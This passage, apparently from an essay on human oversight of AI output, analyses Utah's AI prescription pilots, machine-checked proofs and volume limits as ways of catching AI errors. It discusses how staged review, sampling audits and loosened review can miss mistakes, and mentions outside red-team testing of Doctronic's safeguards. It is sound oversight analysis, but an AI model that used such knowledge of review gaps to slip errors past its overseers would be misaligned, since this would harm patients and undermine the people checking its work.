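On 5 October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system write new prescriptions for acne in an app from Nolla Health. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it is issued. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor then reviews prescriptions after they are issued, up to the 500th patient, and later checks only a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients, which may mean 500 more after the first 100. The pilot runs for a year.

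Doctronic's agreement has the same structure but larger numbers, with 250 patients before issue and 1,000 afterwards. The table shows what a perfect result at each stage would prove, assuming each patient receives one decision and the doctors notice every mistake.

| Stage | Patients | Highest error rate that no errors would rule in | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, before issue | 100 | 3% | 10% |
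| Nolla, afterwards, to the 500th | 400 | 0.7% | 33% |
| Doctronic, before issue | 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Doctronic, afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |

The third column uses 95% confidence. The first hundred acne patients can therefore show that a system often makes mistakes, but probably won't show that it harms one patient in a thousand. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes should be mild, but much less so for drugs where a rare mistake can kill.

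Doctors do not notice every mistake. If they notice half, finding no mistakes among 100 patients is consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. Doctors also disagree with each other when there is no mistake, so someone has to examine each disagreement and decide who was right. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the AI, but it makes the review an imprecise way to measure its errors. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. Four disagreements among 100 patients would fit that record, but also an underlying disagreement rate anywhere from 1% to 10%.

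The weekly sample is meant instead to show whether the system is getting worse. Neither account gives its size, so suppose it is 20 prescriptions. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a doctor would see at least one error in 64% of weeks instead of 18%. One error in a week would be weak evidence of a change. Three or more in four weeks would be a better warning, because this would happen about 77% of the time at the higher rate and only 5% at the lower one. If the app issued 500 prescriptions a week, about 100 patients would have received a wrong one during those four weeks.

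A good record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve requests that it used to refer, the new approvals will be cases that the old version treated as doubtful, and the record provides little evidence about those. The count of patients should restart after such a change, at least for the kinds of case it affects.

Companies and officials may also relax the plan. Under the Doctronic agreement, doctors review every decision for the 1,000 patients in the second phase. Fierce Healthcare later described the company as sampling 10% of cases in that phase. If that means 100 patients, finding no errors would put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, instead of 0.3%. The article may have described the plan loosely, but the agreement lets the state approve changes in writing.

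So far, review has not loosened quickly. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the phase where doctors check everything. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that after three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it was too early for firm conclusions. The state has since removed one drug from the list.

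Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and said it had learned of the pilot only once the system was live. The pilot continued, and the state set up a joint working group with the board. Doctors on the board might have pressed for a larger first phase, or for a rule that returns the system to full approval after a set number of serious errors. Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows which errors will occur.

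### Output that carries a proof

People need not check some kinds of output, because a simple program can do it with certainty. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At one line a second, a person would need about 4,700 hours to read it, or nearly eight years of the reviewers' time in the worked example. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The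 mathematician Michael Rubinstein also reports computer checks that confirmed it, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to confirm that a proof of this kind ends with the theorem they wanted, that its definitions mean what mathematicians mean by them, and that it relies on no extra assumptions. What they have to read is short compared with the proof, and would be no longer if the proof were ten times as long. This is the case in Gan's formula where machines can do all the checking.

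The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

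A proof covers only what is in its statement. Anthropic gives the example of a proof about test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors. It shows that these programs, which run one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or whether the results are right. A busy manager who hears that a library is "proved secure" may assume that it covers all of these. Reviewers of proved software therefore have a smaller but more specialised job than before, because they must notice what the statement leaves out.

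Policy questions rarely come with an agreed statement, whereas mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis says. To prove that the employment tribunal fees were lawful, someone would first have had to define an acceptable standard of living and predict how low-paid workers would respond to a £390 charge. The minister and the Supreme Court disagreed about both. The rules on children in care required social workers to visit as soon as was "reasonably practicable", a phrase that drafters use because nobody can list all the circumstances in advance.

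Software could prove that a benefits system pays every claimant what the regulations say, but not that the regulations are fair or that the minister consulted the right people. If officials tried to write fairness as a formal statement, reviewers would have to spend their time on that statement, because it would contain the important decisions. Proof would still be useful, because it would free reviewers from checking the arithmetic.

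### Limits on volume and on each item

An organisation can also limit how many items reviewers receive. In the worked example, holding the volume at 1,200 items rather than letting it double would leave 44 missed defects instead of 146. The other 1,200 items would be delayed or never produced, and some of them would have been useful. Pavelle of Doctronic says that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. Doctronic sells prescription renewals, so it has an interest in a high figure, but a queue for renewals certainly does some harm.

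The Utah pilots limit volume at the start, when nobody knows how well the systems work. Nolla's first stage is limited to 100 patients, so the doctors cannot fall behind. A temporary cap seems better than a permanent one, because the delay ends once the evidence has been collected.

Both pilots also limit what a single decision can do. Nolla's system can choose only from topical treatments that people have approved in advance, and it does not treat severe acne. Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or supply a controlled substance. A mistaken 30-day renewal can last a month before someone asks for another.

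Some evidence suggests that such limits work. Outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system found possible weaknesses, according to the status report, but Utah's AI office concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of harm to ordinary users and that firm blocks prevented unauthorised supply of controlled drugs. Such a block protects patients even when the AI makes a mistake and the doctor overlooks it. The limits will probably widen, since Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown the system is safe.

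Limits on size are harder to get right. Suppose a long item takes 60 minutes to read, plus 10 minutes to understand the context. If the producer splits it into six and the reviewer has to work out the context again for each part, the total rises from 70 minutes to 120. Splitting is worthwhile if reviewers read short items more carefully, or if they can reject one part and keep the rest, as Australian senators can by rejecting a single provision. It makes review harder if the parts make sense only together. England's rules on face coverings were hard to follow for this reason, because they were scattered across several instruments.

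Producers also adapt to limits. They will tend to make each item larger if the number of items is capped, and to send more items if their size is capped. An organisation that controls its own AI agents can set both caps together, but arXiv or an open-source project can only guess how its contributors will respond. None of these limits has been tested in a trial like MASAI, and their effect on missed defects has so far only been calculated.

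The table sets each design beside its nearest equivalent in Parliament.

| Design | Parliamentary counterpart | Best evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The sift of proposed negative instruments after Brexit | A randomised trial with two years of follow-up | Reviewers expect nothing in low-scoring items, or never see them |
| Referral by the system itself | A department choosing the affirmative procedure for its own instrument | Five months of small-scale results from company doctors | Confident mistakes, and pressure to refer less |
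| Random audit | None, though correcting instruments reveal some misses | Medical follow-up that exposed weak scores | Samples that are too small, or auditors who miss the same things |
| Looser review after a good record | Acts that require approval only for the first use of a power | Two pilots in their early stages | Rare errors, and changes that make the record out of date |
| Machine-checkable proof | The National Archives' check of an instrument's form | Large proofs in mathematics and software | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
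| Limits on volume or on each item | Cabinet committee approval before a department lays an instrument | Outside testing of one system's safeguards, but no trial | Useful work waits, and producers work around the limit |
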